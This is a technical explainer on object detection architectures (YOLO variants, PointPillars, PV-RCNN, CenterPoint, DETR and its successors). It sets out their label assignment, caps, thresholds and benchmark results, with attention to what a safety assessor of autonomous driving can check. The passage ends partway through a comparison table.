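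YOLO26 therefore treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it looks for candidates, though the network still learns the true size. In a test by Jocher and colleagues on the smaller YOLO11s model, this raised AP for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6. Lengthening short sides to only 8 pixels lowered it to 27.7. This drop is odd because the 8-pixel setting can only add candidates, so the differences may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

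### Two heads, and no non-maximum suppression

YOLOv10 (2024), from Tsinghua University, can run without non-maximum suppression. It trains two heads on the same backbone. A head is the last part of the network, which turns feature maps into boxes. In the one-to-many head, several cells learn to predict each object. In the one-to-one head, only one cell learns to predict the object, and the others learn to predict "background", even neighbours that cover almost the same part of the image.

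Training with the one-to-one head alone would give the backbone few positive examples, so the one-to-many head supplies more. Both heads rank cells by the same task-aligned score, which keeps their training signals consistent.

After training, the detector needs only the one-to-one head. It keeps the highest-scoring boxes that meet the confidence threshold, without comparing them for overlap. DETR also pairs each object with a single prediction, using Hungarian matching.

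YOLO26 works the same way, with ten positive cells per object in one head and one in the other. YOLOv10 gives the two heads equal weight throughout training, but YOLO26 starts with weights of 0.8 for the one-to-many head and 0.2 for the one-to-one head, and shifts them steadily to 0.1 and 0.9. Jocher and colleagues found that shifting the weights raised the one-to-one head's AP from 46.4 to 46.7. At all five model sizes, that head still scores 0.6 to 0.8 points below the one-to-many head with non-maximum suppression.

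The one-to-one head learns to avoid duplicate boxes instead of applying an overlap limit that an engineer could check beforehand. Only testing can show whether it sometimes outputs two boxes for one person or one box for two people.

### How much of the progress is architecture?

Jocher and colleagues also report how much each change between YOLO11s and YOLO26s, the second-smallest models in their families, affected accuracy. Removing distribution focal loss lowered AP by 0.6 points from 47.0. An extra loss term, the rule for small objects and a small refinement of the network together raised it back to 47.0.

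The remaining 1.6 points, measured with non-maximum suppression, came from the new weighting of the two heads, a different optimiser, pre-training on another dataset and a search for better training settings. Some of these could probably improve an older YOLO too, so the higher score is weak evidence that YOLO26 has a better architecture, although its design makes non-maximum suppression optional.

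### Attention inside a YOLO

YOLOv12 (2025) relies heavily on attention, the core mechanism of transformers. For each cell, attention calculates how relevant other cells are and mixes in their features in proportion, so distant parts of the image can influence a prediction. The computation required grows with the square of the number of cells. JetBrains' *Best Object Detection Models for Machine Learning in 2026* describes how YOLOv12 reduces it by dividing the feature map into areas and applying attention within each. For example, splitting 1,600 cells into four equal areas cuts the number of cell pairs from 2.56 million to 640,000.

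YOLOv12 is still a single-stage detector because it predicts boxes from grid cells rather than from queries. According to Sapkota and Karkee, the two smaller versions of the next generation, YOLO27, will keep the grid, while the two larger ones will use queries and a transformer decoder. Ultralytics has not yet released YOLO27 or set a launch date.

### The hand-set choices that remain

Anchor sizes, proposal counts and pooling grids have gone, but YOLO26 still depends on many numbers that a designer or user chose.

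| Choice | Value in YOLO26 | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 640 × 640 pixels | How many pixels a distant object gets |
| Cell spacing | 8, 16 and 32 pixels | The 8,400 prediction slots |
| Positive cells per object | 10 in one head, 1 in the other | How many cells learn from each object |
| Rule for small objects | Sides under 8 pixels count as 16 | Whether tiny objects take part in training |
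| Weights of the two heads | 0.8 and 0.2, moving to 0.1 and 0.9 | Which head training favours |
| Maximum output of the one-to-one head | 300 boxes | The most objects it can report |
| Head used after training | Set by the user | Whether non-maximum suppression runs |
| NMS limit and confidence threshold | Set by the user | Which boxes the planner receives |

### "YOLO" names many different models

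No single group controls the name, and a higher number doesn't mean that the same team improved its own earlier model.

| Version | Made by | Main change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO (2015) | Redmon and colleagues | One grid, 98 boxes |
| YOLOv2 (2016) | Redmon and Farhadi | Clustered anchors |
| YOLOv3 (2018) | Redmon and Farhadi | Three grids |
| YOLOX (2021) | Megvii | No anchors |
| YOLOv8 (2023) | Ultralytics | No anchors, but a limit on box size |
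| YOLOv10 (2024) | Tsinghua University | Two heads, optional NMS |
| YOLOv12 (2025) | University at Buffalo and University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | Attention throughout |
| YOLO26 (2026) | Ultralytics | Two heads, no limit on box size |

A safety assessor who reads "we use YOLO" needs to record the exact version, codebase, weights file, software release, image size, head, thresholds and export settings. The version number alone can be ambiguous, because loading YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 in current Ultralytics software gives updated weights instead of the originals. YOLOv12 exists in two codebases, and JetBrains reports that its creators warned against the Ultralytics one in June 2025, citing unstable training and higher memory use.

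The choice of head is especially easy to get wrong. JetBrains calls non-maximum suppression redundant from YOLOv10 onward, and Jocher and colleagues describe the one-to-one head as YOLO26's default. Yet Ultralytics now runs the one-to-many head with non-maximum suppression unless the user sets the "nms" option to False. An earlier edition of Ultralytics' guide gave the opposite default, so the same weights and command can produce different boxes after a software update.

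Published figures also combine results from the two heads. Jocher and colleagues say in summary that YOLO26 reaches 40.9 to 57.5 mAP in 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds. The accuracy figures come from the one-to-many head, but Ultralytics measured the times with the one-to-one head.

Exporting a model, which means converting it for a particular chip or runtime, can change the head again. Several formats for embedded hardware, including Edge TPU and Qualcomm QNN, don't support the one-to-one output, so the exporter issues a warning and switches to the one-to-many head. By default, exported models also leave non-maximum suppression to the software that receives their output, so the overlap limit may be set in code written by another team. If the exporter builds non-maximum suppression into the model, the output has the same format as the one-to-one head's, with up to 300 rows of six numbers, so an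 assessor can't tell from the format alone which head is running in the car.

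## PointPillars and PV-RCNN: finding objects in laser scans

Faster R-CNN and YOLO take a full grid of pixels as input. A laser scanner produces a list of points, each with three coordinates and a reflectance value, which records how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. The order of the points carries no information, but an ordinary network would treat a reordered list as a different input. The number of points also changes from scan to scan, and most of the space around the car contains none.

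Detectors therefore convert the points into a form that a network can process. Some divide space into small 3D boxes called voxels, which makes convolution possible but blurs the exact positions. Others work on the points directly, which keeps the positions but takes too much computation on large scans, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*. VoxelNet, an early voxel detector, took 225 milliseconds per scan, including 190 to turn the points into features.

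### PointPillars: columns instead of voxels

Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) made this step much faster in *PointPillars* by dividing only the ground into squares of 16 × 16 centimetres. Each square is the base of a pillar, a vertical column that holds all the points above it. They tested the detector on KITTI, a set of street recordings from 2012 made with cameras and a 64-beam laser scanner. The network for cars covers 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side, which makes 440 × 500 = 220,000 pillars. Only about 6,000 to 9,000 of them contain any points.

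The network needs an input of fixed size, so it accepts at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points per pillar. If a scan exceeds either limit, the software keeps a random sample of the pillars or points. It fills unused places with zeros.

Each point starts with four numbers: x, y, z and reflectance. PointPillars adds three for the point's offset from the average position of the points in its pillar and two for its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre, making nine in total. For example, a point 10.05 metres ahead falls in the pillar that runs from 9.92 to 10.08 metres, so its forward offset from the centre is 0.05 metres.

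A small network turns each point's nine numbers into 64 features, using the same weights for every point, and then keeps the highest value of each feature within each pillar. The highest value doesn't depend on the order of the points, and a pillar ends up with 64 numbers whether it held one point or a hundred.

The software then puts each pillar's features back at the pillar's position on the ground and fills the remaining positions with zeros. The result is a pseudo-image, a picture of the scene from above with 64 channels instead of the usual three for red, green and blue. A backbone of ordinary 2D convolutions processes it at three resolutions and joins the results into one feature map.

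From here on, PointPillars works like a single-stage image detector with anchors. An object seen from above has the same size at any distance, so each class needs only one anchor size. The car anchor is 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 long and 1.5 high, and the pedestrian anchor is 0.6 wide, 0.8 long and 1.73 high. Each cell has two copies of each anchor, one pointing along the test car's direction of travel and one across it. A car anchor is positive if its IoU with a true box, as seen from above, exceeds 0.6, and negative if it is below 0.45. For pedestrians and cyclists the limits are 0.5 and 0.35. As in Faster R-CNN, the anchor with the highest IoU for each object is always positive.

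The offsets resemble those of Faster R-CNN, except that the network measures horizontal errors against the anchor's diagonal and adds a term for heading:

Δx = (x − x_a) / √(w_a² + l_a²)  Δθ = sin(θ − θ_a)

An error of 0.1 in Δx therefore moves a car box by 42 centimetres and a pedestrian box by 10. The sine of 180 degrees is zero, so this heading term does not distinguish a car from the same car facing backwards, and a separate output predicts which of the two directions is right. Focal loss trains the class scores, and non-maximum suppression uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

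### What the caps throw away

The 12,000-pillar cap hardly matters on KITTI, because the number of occupied pillars rarely comes close to it. But detectors tested on KITTI use only the points inside the front camera's view, about a tenth of each scan, and a driving car has to process the whole scan. If a scan filled 15,000 pillars, the software would discard one in five. A pedestrian who occupied three pillars would lose at least one in about half of such scans, and all three in about one scan in 125.

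In *End-to-End Multi-View Fusion for 3D Object Detection in LiDAR Point Clouds*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out that random discarding also makes the output unstable, since two runs on the same scan may keep different points. Their method, dynamic voxelization, keeps every point and records which pillar it belongs to. In their own version of PointPillars, tested on full Waymo scans with a cap of 48,000 pillars, this change raised AP from 56.6 to 59.3 for vehicles and from 59.3 to 60.8 for pedestrians. They measured accuracy and running time, but not how much the output varied between runs.

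The caps do have one safety advantage, because they limit the encoder's work, which would otherwise grow with the number of points. Removing them should have little effect on PointPillars' running time, because encoding takes only 1.3 of the 16.2 milliseconds per scan and the backbone always processes a pseudo-image of the same size. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without the caps, average running time stayed the same for vehicles and fell slightly for pedestrians.

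### PV-RCNN: proposals from voxels, refinement from keypoints

PointPillars does not use the laser points again after it builds its pseudo-image. *PV-RCNN* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) presents a two-stage detector that finds candidate boxes on a grid, then refines them using features gathered around the laser points.

The first stage divides space into voxels of 5 × 5 × 10 centimetres and gives each occupied voxel the average coordinates and reflectance of its points. KITTI's detection range contains about 90 million such voxels, almost all of them empty, so the detector uses sparse convolutions, which skip the empty regions. A series of these layers produces grids at four resolutions, the coarsest with cells 40 centimetres across. The detector flattens the coarsest grid into a map seen from above, with 176 × 200 cells, and places two anchors per class on each cell. It then uses non-maximum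 suppression with an IoU limit of 0.7 and keeps the 100 best proposals.

Faster R-CNN would now cut each proposal's features out of the map, but here the cells are too coarse to place a box edge precisely, and most are empty. The finer grids hold more detail, but a typical KITTI scan has 18,000 occupied voxels at the third level. Comparing each voxel with 216 positions in each of 100 proposals would take 389 million distance calculations. PV-RCNN first condenses the scan into 2,048 keypoints, which cuts that number to 44 million, though building the keypoints also takes computation.

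Farthest-point sampling selects the keypoints from the original points. It starts with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. The keypoints therefore spread over the whole scene instead of bunching close to the car, where the laser points are densest.

Each keypoint then collects features from its surroundings, a step called voxel set abstraction. At each of the four grid resolutions, the detector finds the occupied voxels within two set distances of the keypoint, from 0.4 and 0.8 metres on the finest grid to 2.4 and 4.8 metres on the coarsest. A small network processes each voxel's features and its position relative to the keypoint, and the detector keeps the highest value of each feature across the voxels, as PointPillars does across the points in a pillar. If too many voxels are in range, the detector picks some at random, so PV-RCNN has a random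 step too. The keypoint also receives features from the raw points nearby and from the map seen from above.

Many keypoints lie on the road or on buildings. Another small network estimates how likely each keypoint is to be inside an object and multiplies the keypoint's features by that probability. Training this network needs no extra annotation, because the labeled boxes already mark which points are inside objects.

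To refine a proposal, PV-RCNN places a 6 × 6 × 6 grid of positions inside it. Each position gathers features from keypoints within 0.8 and 1.6 metres, including some outside the box, which helps when the first stage has drawn the box too small. From these features the second stage predicts corrections to the box and a confidence score. The target for that score depends on the proposal's IoU with the true box:

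y = min(1, max(0, 2 × IoU − 0.5))

A proposal should score 0 if its IoU is 0.25 or less, 0.5 if its IoU is 0.5, and 1 if its IoU is 0.75 or more. The score estimates how well the box fits rather than how likely it is to contain a car.

Finally, non-maximum suppression runs again with an IoU limit of 0.01. The limit is this low because solid objects cannot occupy the same space, so almost any overlap between 3D boxes suggests a duplicate. But predicted boxes are never exact, so the boxes of two separate objects can overlap too. If two pedestrians stand shoulder to shoulder and their 60-centimetre-wide boxes overlap by 2 centimetres, the IoU is 0.017 and the detector deletes one of the boxes. With PointPillars' limit of 0.5, the boxes would have to overlap by 40 centimetres before one was deleted.

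Shi and colleagues tested how much each part of PV-RCNN contributes, using cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI's validation scans. The first stage alone scored 80.9 AP and the full detector 84.8. Pooling directly from the voxels, without keypoints, gave 82.9, so the keypoints account for about half the gain. Removing the keypoint weighting lowered the full detector's score to 83.0, and training the confidence as ordinary classification lowered it to 82.5. The features taken from raw points added less than 0.1, so the raw points seem to help mainly by determining where the keypoints are placed.

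### A pedestrian at 10, 30 and 60 metres

The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A 64-beam scanner has beams roughly 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 10 metres, a pedestrian modelled as a flat panel 0.6 metres wide and 1.73 metres tall spans 3.4 by 9.9 degrees, so it returns about 17 × 25 = 425 points. A real person returns fewer because there are gaps between the limbs.

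| Distance | Points | PointPillars, KITTI settings | PV-RCNN, KITTI settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | About 425 | About 4 pillars with 113 points each; the cap discards 13 from each | About 200 occupied voxels |
| 30 m | About 47 | About 4 pillars with 12 points each | About 47 voxels with one point each |
| 60 m | About 12 | Nothing: the pedestrian network's range ends at 48 m | About 12 voxels with one point each |

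The cap on points per pillar does little harm at 10 metres, because the remaining hundred points describe the surface well. The range limit matters far more. Lang and colleagues trained a separate network for pedestrians and cyclists, with a grid that ends 48 metres ahead. The software discards the points from a person at 60 metres before they reach the network, so lowering the confidence threshold cannot make the network detect that person. An assessor can find this limit in the configuration file.

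PV-RCNN's grid extends to 70.4 metres for every class, so the pedestrian's 12 points at 60 metres do at least enter the network. KITTI scans have one keypoint for every three or four occupied pillars, so probably only a few keypoints land on the pedestrian. At 10 metres the sampling skips nearly all of the 425 points, while at 60 metres the points are farther apart and a larger share of them become keypoints.

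Twelve laser points are hardly enough to tell a person from a post. Lang and colleagues found that PointPillars easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, and often mixed up pedestrians and cyclists. Accuracy also falls with distance. On the Waymo dataset, Zhou and colleagues' version of PointPillars, whose grid reached 75 metres, had an AP for pedestrians of 68.0 within 30 metres, 57.0 from 30 to 50 metres and 41.3 beyond that.

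Part of that loss comes from the overhead view, in which a distant person is a few points among empty cells. In the view from the scanner, neighbouring beams stay next to each other at any distance. When Zhou and colleagues added features from this second view and kept every point, AP beyond 50 metres rose to 50.6 and running time increased from 36 to 61 milliseconds per scan.

### Accuracy and speed when they appeared

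PV-RCNN led the KITTI ranking for cars in November 2019. The table gives AP on KITTI's test set at moderate difficulty, with a minimum IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for the other classes.

| | PointPillars (2018) | PV-RCNN (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, 3D boxes | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| Cars, boxes seen from above | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Cyclists, 3D boxes | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| Pedestrians, 3D boxes | 43.5 | Not reported |
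| Scans per second | 62 | Not reported |

For cars, PV-RCNN's lead over PointPillars shrinks from seven points to four when height is left out of the scoring. Much of its advantage therefore comes from placing the top and bottom of the box more accurately, which matters less for planning than the car's position on the road.

The speed of 62 scans per second applies to a desktop graphics card processing only the front camera's view. Lang and colleagues warn that a working car has to process the whole scan, perhaps on a slower chip. On full Waymo scans, Zhou and colleagues' version took 41 milliseconds for vehicles, or about 24 scans per second. In *PV-RCNN++*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report that an improved version of PV-RCNN processes 10 scans per second on the same dataset, about three times as fast as the original. The original would therefore process roughly three scans per second,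 and a car at 45 mph would travel between six and seven metres while it processed each one.

PV-RCNN is slow partly because it uses farthest-point sampling, which takes time that grows with the square of the number of points. PV-RCNN++ samples only in and around the proposals, and divides the scan into sectors processed in parallel. This saves time and puts more keypoints on likely objects, but an object without a proposal gets few keypoints or none.

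Some of the accuracy gap may come from training. When Lang and colleagues rebuilt several older encoders in a single codebase, the encoders scored 1 to 10 points of mAP higher than their published results. For the encoders with hand-written features, about half the gain came from copying annotated objects from other scans and pasting them into the training scene. PV-RCNN was trained with the same technique, but its network, training schedule and other settings differed from those of PointPillars, so the table cannot show how much the second stage contributed. The four-point gain over PV-RCNN's own first stage is better evidence of that contribution.

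### Comparing the hand-set choices

| Choice | PointPillars on KITTI | PV-RCNN on KITTI | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range ahead | 70.4 m for cars, 48 m for pedestrians and cyclists | 70.4 m | Where detection stops |
| Height limits for cars | 3 m below to 1 m above the scanner | The same | Which points count on hills |
| Grid size | 16 × 16 cm, full height | 5 × 5 × 10 cm | How much the grid blurs positions |
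| Caps | 12,000 pillars, 100 points in each | Voxels gathered per keypoint | When random discarding begins |
| Anchors | One size and height per class, two headings | Average size per class, two headings | Which objects are easy to match |
| Keypoints | None | 2,048 | How densely the second stage samples the scene |
| Proposals kept | None | 100 | The most objects it can report |
| Final NMS limit | 0.5 | 0.01 | How far two finished boxes may overlap |

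Grid size affects accuracy more for some classes of object than for others. Enlarging the pillars from 16 to 28 centimetres raised PointPillars' speed to 105 scans per second. Accuracy held steady for cars, and most of the loss was in detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Averaging accuracy across classes would hide part of that loss.

The height settings assume a fairly flat road and a scanner mounted at a known height. PointPillars centres its car anchors one metre below the scanner. If the road ahead begins to climb at 4%, a car 50 metres up the slope sits two metres higher than the anchor, and the software discards the points from about half of the car because they lie above the grid's upper limit. Mounting the same scanner on a lorry's roof would shift every object downwards relative to the scanner by the difference in height, so an engineer would need to adjust the settings and probably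 retrain the network.

### CenterPoint: centres instead of anchors

Two anchors at right angles suit traffic moving along or across the road, but fit a turning car badly. Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, replaced the anchors with centre points. Their detector, CenterPoint, can use the PointPillars or VoxelNet encoder and changes what comes after it. *AFDet* (2020) also put an anchor-free head on the PointPillars encoder.

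For each class, CenterPoint predicts a heatmap of the scene from above, with a peak at each predicted object centre. The training target is a smooth bump around each true centre, so nearby cells also receive a training signal from the object. At each peak, the detector reads off a small correction to the position, the height above ground, the size, the sine and cosine of the heading, and the velocity. Like YOLOX and YOLOv8, CenterPoint has no anchor settings, so it needs no anchor headings or IoU limits for label assignment, but it still uses non-maximum suppression.

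Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of head on the same encoders, using Waymo data and AP weighted by heading accuracy. With the PointPillars encoder, switching to the centre-based head raised the score from 64.1 to 66.5 for vehicles and from 50.8 to 57.4 for pedestrians. They also split the objects by how far each object's heading differed from the grid's axes.

| Angle to the grid | Vehicles: anchors | Vehicles: centres | Pedestrians: anchors | Pedestrians: centres |
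|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15° | 67.1 | 67.8 | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 15–30° | 47.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 | 42.1 |
| 30–45° | 45.4 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 35.7 |

"Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking" concludes that detectors using object centres cope much better with rotated objects than those using anchor boxes. For vehicles, this holds only at rotations above 30 degrees, which account for 8% of vehicles. For pedestrians, the gain is 8 to 10 points at every angle, so rotation cannot be the main reason for it.

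Label assignment may be the cause. The PointPillars version has cells 32 centimetres apart, so a pedestrian can stand 16 centimetres from the nearest anchor along both axes. For a 0.6 × 0.8 metre box, that offset reduces the IoU to 0.42, below the 0.5 needed for a positive match. A car with the same offset still has an IoU of 0.8. Many pedestrians would then match only the one anchor that the best-overlap rule guarantees. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

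CenterPoint also has an optional second stage, much simpler than PV-RCNN's. It reads the feature map at the centre of the box and at the middle of each of its four sides, then predicts a correction and a confidence with the same IoU formula. With the VoxelNet encoder, this stage added 1.8 points for vehicles and 2.6 for pedestrians, and took 6 milliseconds. Adding PV-RCNN's voxel set abstraction took another 21 milliseconds and brought no improvement. The second stage didn't help on the much sparser nuScenes scans, so whether refinement is worth the extra time depends partly on the sensor.

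### What detectors of 2025 and 2026 keep

Pillars are still in use, as Waymo's STELLAR shows, and so are the caps. *Efficient 3D Perception on Multi-Sweep Point Cloud with Gumbel Spatial Pruning* (2024) still describes the caps as the usual method, five years after Zhou and colleagues showed how to remove them. It switches to dynamic voxelization because it merges several scans into one, and padding and sampling that many points takes too many computing resources.

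Detectors now also use the view from above to combine camera and LiDAR data. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, call this the dominant approach to combining the two. These detectors project camera features onto the same ground grid as the laser features, so one head can use both.

Their own detector, RoboDistill, takes its image features from a large pretrained vision model and uses the detection head from *Voxel R-CNN* (2020). Like PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN refines proposals in a second stage, but it pools features directly from the voxels instead of using keypoints.

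## DETR: predict a set of boxes with a transformer

Most of the detectors described so far output several boxes for the same object and then delete the extras with non-maximum suppression. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to output the final list of boxes directly. Their detector, DETR ("detection transformer"), has no anchors, no proposal step and no non-maximum suppression. A transformer is a network built from attention layers, a design that came from machine translation.

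### From an image to a list of cells

DETR starts with an ordinary convolutional backbone, ResNet-50 in the main model. Its feature map has one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1,280 × 800 image becomes 40 × 25 = 1,000 cells. Another layer reduces each cell's 2,048 features to 256.

The transformer treats these cells as a list, but attention ignores their order. DETR therefore adds a position encoding to each cell, made of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Half of the encoding's 256 numbers represent the cell's horizontal position and half its vertical position. DETR scored 39.2 AP on COCO with these encodings added once at the start, and 32.8 with none for the cells.

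Six encoder layers then let every cell collect information from every other cell. Each cell's features produce three shorter vectors, q, k and v, through learned multiplications. The weight of cell j for cell i, and the new features z of cell i, are

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where d is the length of the vectors, 32 in DETR. The weights for each cell add up to 1. If there were only three cells and the scaled products were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every layer runs eight such calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned multiplications.

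DETR's encoder uses attention, which combines information from both ends of a long lorry in one layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring cells and so needs many layers to do the same. Removing the encoder lowered DETR's AP by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects.

### A hundred learned queries

The decoder starts from 100 queries, each a vector of 256 numbers that is learned in training and is the same for every image. Each of the six decoder layers applies attention twice, first to share information among the queries and then to bring in features from the 1,000 cells.

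The same small network turns each query's final vector into one prediction, producing all 100 predictions at once. Each prediction gives the centre, width and height of a box as fractions of the image size, and a probability for each class and for "no object".

Carion and colleagues plotted the boxes that 20 of the queries produced across COCO's validation images. Each query tended to produce boxes of certain sizes in certain areas, and almost all of them also produced some boxes that span the whole image, which are common in COCO. This specialisation partly serves the purpose of anchors, which a designer chooses, but DETR learns it from the training photographs, so an engineer can't read it in a configuration file. In a detector trained on road images, it would probably reflect where the camera sat on the car.

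### Matching three queries to two pedestrians

DETR's label assignment gives each real object exactly one query. It compares every object with every query and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. For an object of class c with true box b, and a query that predicts box b̂ and gives class c the probability p(c),

cost = −p(c) + 5 × L1(b, b̂) + 2 × (1 − GIoU(b, b̂))

L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the four numbers of the two boxes. It grows with the size of the boxes even when the relative error stays the same, so DETR combines it with generalised IoU, which does not depend on size:

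GIoU = IoU − (area of E − area of union) / area of E

Here E is the smallest box that encloses both boxes. Ordinary IoU is zero for any two boxes that don't touch, however far apart they are. Generalised IoU keeps falling as the gap widens, so a nearer box still scores higher.

Suppose an image 1,000 pixels wide shows two pedestrians, A and B. Each is 100 pixels wide, and their centres are 400 and 550 pixels from the left edge. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every predicted box has the correct width, height and vertical position.

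| Query | Centre of its box | p(pedestrian) | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 0.9 | −0.13 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 370 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 550 | 0.6 | 2.55 | −0.60 |

Query 1 is 20 pixels from A, or 0.02 of the image width, and overlaps A with an IoU of 80/120. The cost of matching it to A is −0.9 + 5 × 0.02 + 2 × (1 − 80/120) = −0.13. Query 1 is 130 pixels from B, or 0.13 of the image width, with a gap of 30 pixels inside an enclosing box 230 pixels wide, so the generalised IoU is −30/230 = −0.13. The cost of matching it to B is −0.9 + 5 × 0.13 + 2 × 1.13 = 2.01.

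The pairing with the lowest total of the six possible joins query 1 to A and query 3 to B, for a total of −0.73. The next lowest, which joins query 2 to A, has a total of −0.23. For 100 queries and seven objects there would be about 80 trillion pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all.

Training then moves query 1's prediction towards A and query 3's towards B. It also trains query 2 to output "no object", even though that query's box overlaps A with an IoU of 0.54. The loss is −log p(c) plus the same two box terms for a matched query, and one tenth of −log p(no object) for an unmatched query. Without the division by ten, the unmatched queries would outweigh the matched ones in the loss, because COCO images contain seven objects on average, which leaves 93 of the 100 queries unmatched.

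The algorithm minimises the total, so it doesn't always match a query to the object it fits best. If query 3's box were at 750 instead of 550, the pairing with the lowest total would match query 2 to A and query 1 to B, even though query 1 almost covers A. A change in one query can therefore change which object another query is trained to predict.

### Why duplicates become rare

Faster R-CNN trains several anchors to detect the same car, while DETR trains only one query to detect it and penalizes duplicates from the others. Attention between queries makes this possible, because one query's output can depend on what another has already detected.

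Carion and colleagues applied non-maximum suppression to the predictions from each of DETR's decoder layers. It raised AP after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged any information. The benefit shrank with each layer, and after the last one suppression slightly lowered AP because it deleted correct boxes.

That result is an average over a test set, and no rule stops DETR from reporting an object twice. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph in which a detector trained with an earlier version of its method puts three boxes on one boy.

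DETR's unmatched queries also output boxes with scores, so users still have to set a confidence threshold or keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring boxes, as Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Reliability of Predictions in Detection Transformers*. For the COCO test, Carion and colleagues replaced each "no object" output with the query's next most likely class, which added 2 points of AP. The published score was therefore computed on more boxes than a planner would want.

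### The hand-set choices that remain

| Choice | Value in 2020 | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | Shorter side 480 to 800 pixels in training | How many pixels a distant object gets |
| Cell spacing | 32 pixels | How finely the feature map samples the image |
| Queries | 100 | The most objects it can report |
| Cost weights | 1 for class, 5 for L1, 2 for generalised IoU | Which query learns from which object |
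| Weight of "no object" | One tenth | The balance between objects and background |
| Layers | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder | How often cells and queries exchange information |
| Training schedule | 500 passes, with a lower learning rate after 400 | How far training gets |
| Confidence threshold | Set by the user | Which boxes the planner receives |

The number of queries limits how many objects DETR can detect in an image, and an assessor can check that limit against the busiest scenes a car will meet. The cost weights are harder to interpret. They influence what each query learns to detect, but an engineer can't work out from an L1 weight of 5 which pedestrians the trained detector will miss.

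### The first comparison with Faster R-CNN

Carion and colleagues improved a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid before comparing it with DETR. They added the generalised IoU loss and DETR's random cropping of training images, and trained it for 109 passes through the data. Together, these changes raised its AP by 1 to 2 points. Both detectors then scored 42.0 AP on COCO with the same type of backbone and about 41 million parameters.

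Despite the equal overall scores, DETR did better on large objects (61.1 to 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 to 26.6). COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, about the size of a single DETR cell. Many distant pedestrians are that small, so choosing DETR for its speed and overall AP could make a car worse at detecting them early.

Halving the spacing between cells raised the score on small objects to only 22.5. It also quadrupled the number of cells, which made attention in the encoder require 16 times as much computation and cut the speed from 28 to 12 images per second.

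DETR also took far longer to train. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) report in *Deformable DETR* that it took 2,000 GPU hours, compared with 380 for the strengthened Faster R-CNN.

### How later versions repaired it

Zhu and colleagues attribute DETR's slow training and poor detection of small objects to attention over the whole feature map. At the start of training, each of 1,000 cells gets a weight of about 0.001, and the network needs many passes to learn to concentrate the weight on the few that matter. Finer maps would help with small objects but require too much computation.

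With deformable attention, each cell samples only four positions per head, chosen by the network, on each of four feature maps. The cells in these maps are 8 to 64 pixels apart, so a 1,280 × 800 image has 21,260 cells in total. Full attention between them would need 452 million weights per head, whereas deformable attention needs 340,000. With this change, DETR needed only 50 passes through the training data to match Faster R-CNN on small objects and beat it overall.

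The best version of Deformable DETR also begins with proposals. Each cell of the encoder's output predicts a box, and the highest-scoring boxes become the decoder's starting queries. It therefore has two steps, like Faster R-CNN, but doesn't use anchors or non-maximum suppression.

DINO addresses the unstable matching by extending an earlier technique called denoising, which adds small random errors to the true boxes and labels and feeds the results to the decoder as extra queries. The network is trained to recover the originals. Each extra query comes from a known object, so this part of training needs no matching. DINO adds a second set of queries with larger errors, which the network is trained to label "no object", so that it learns to reject boxes that are near an object but not accurate enough. After 12 passes through the training data, DINO scored 49.0 AP, compared with 37.9 for Faster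 R-CNN and 15.5 for DETR.

DINO beat its predecessor, DN-DETR, by 5.6 points, but its three new methods account for only 1.4 of them. Choosing queries from the encoder, as Deformable DETR does, added 1.6, and the remaining 2.6 came from what Zhang and colleagues call optimisation and engineering techniques. Even a comparison of two transformer detectors with the same backbone is therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

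DINO was still slow. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) measured it at five images per second on an NVIDIA T4 chip. Their detector, RT-DETR, applies attention only to the coarsest feature map and uses convolutions to combine it with the finer maps. In one comparison, restricting attention this way cut running time by 35% and raised AP by 0.4. RT-DETR then picks 300 encoder features as its starting queries, and its training favours features that give both a confident class and an accurate box.

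RT-DETR processed 108 images per second on the same chip. Part of its speed advantage over DINO comes from using smaller images, 640 × 640 pixels instead of 800 × 1,333. RT-DETR scored 53.1 AP, compared with 52.9 for YOLOv8-L, a large YOLOv8 model that uses the same image size. It also ran about 50% faster than YOLOv8-L when Zhao and colleagues included the time for non-maximum suppression. On small objects, RT-DETR scored slightly lower, at 34.8 AP compared with 35.3.

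All the detectors in the next table have a ResNet-50 backbone, and the scores are for COCO's validation images.

| Detector | Training passes | AP | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, strengthened | 109 | 42.0 | 26.6 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 500 | 42.0 | 20.5 | 61.1 |
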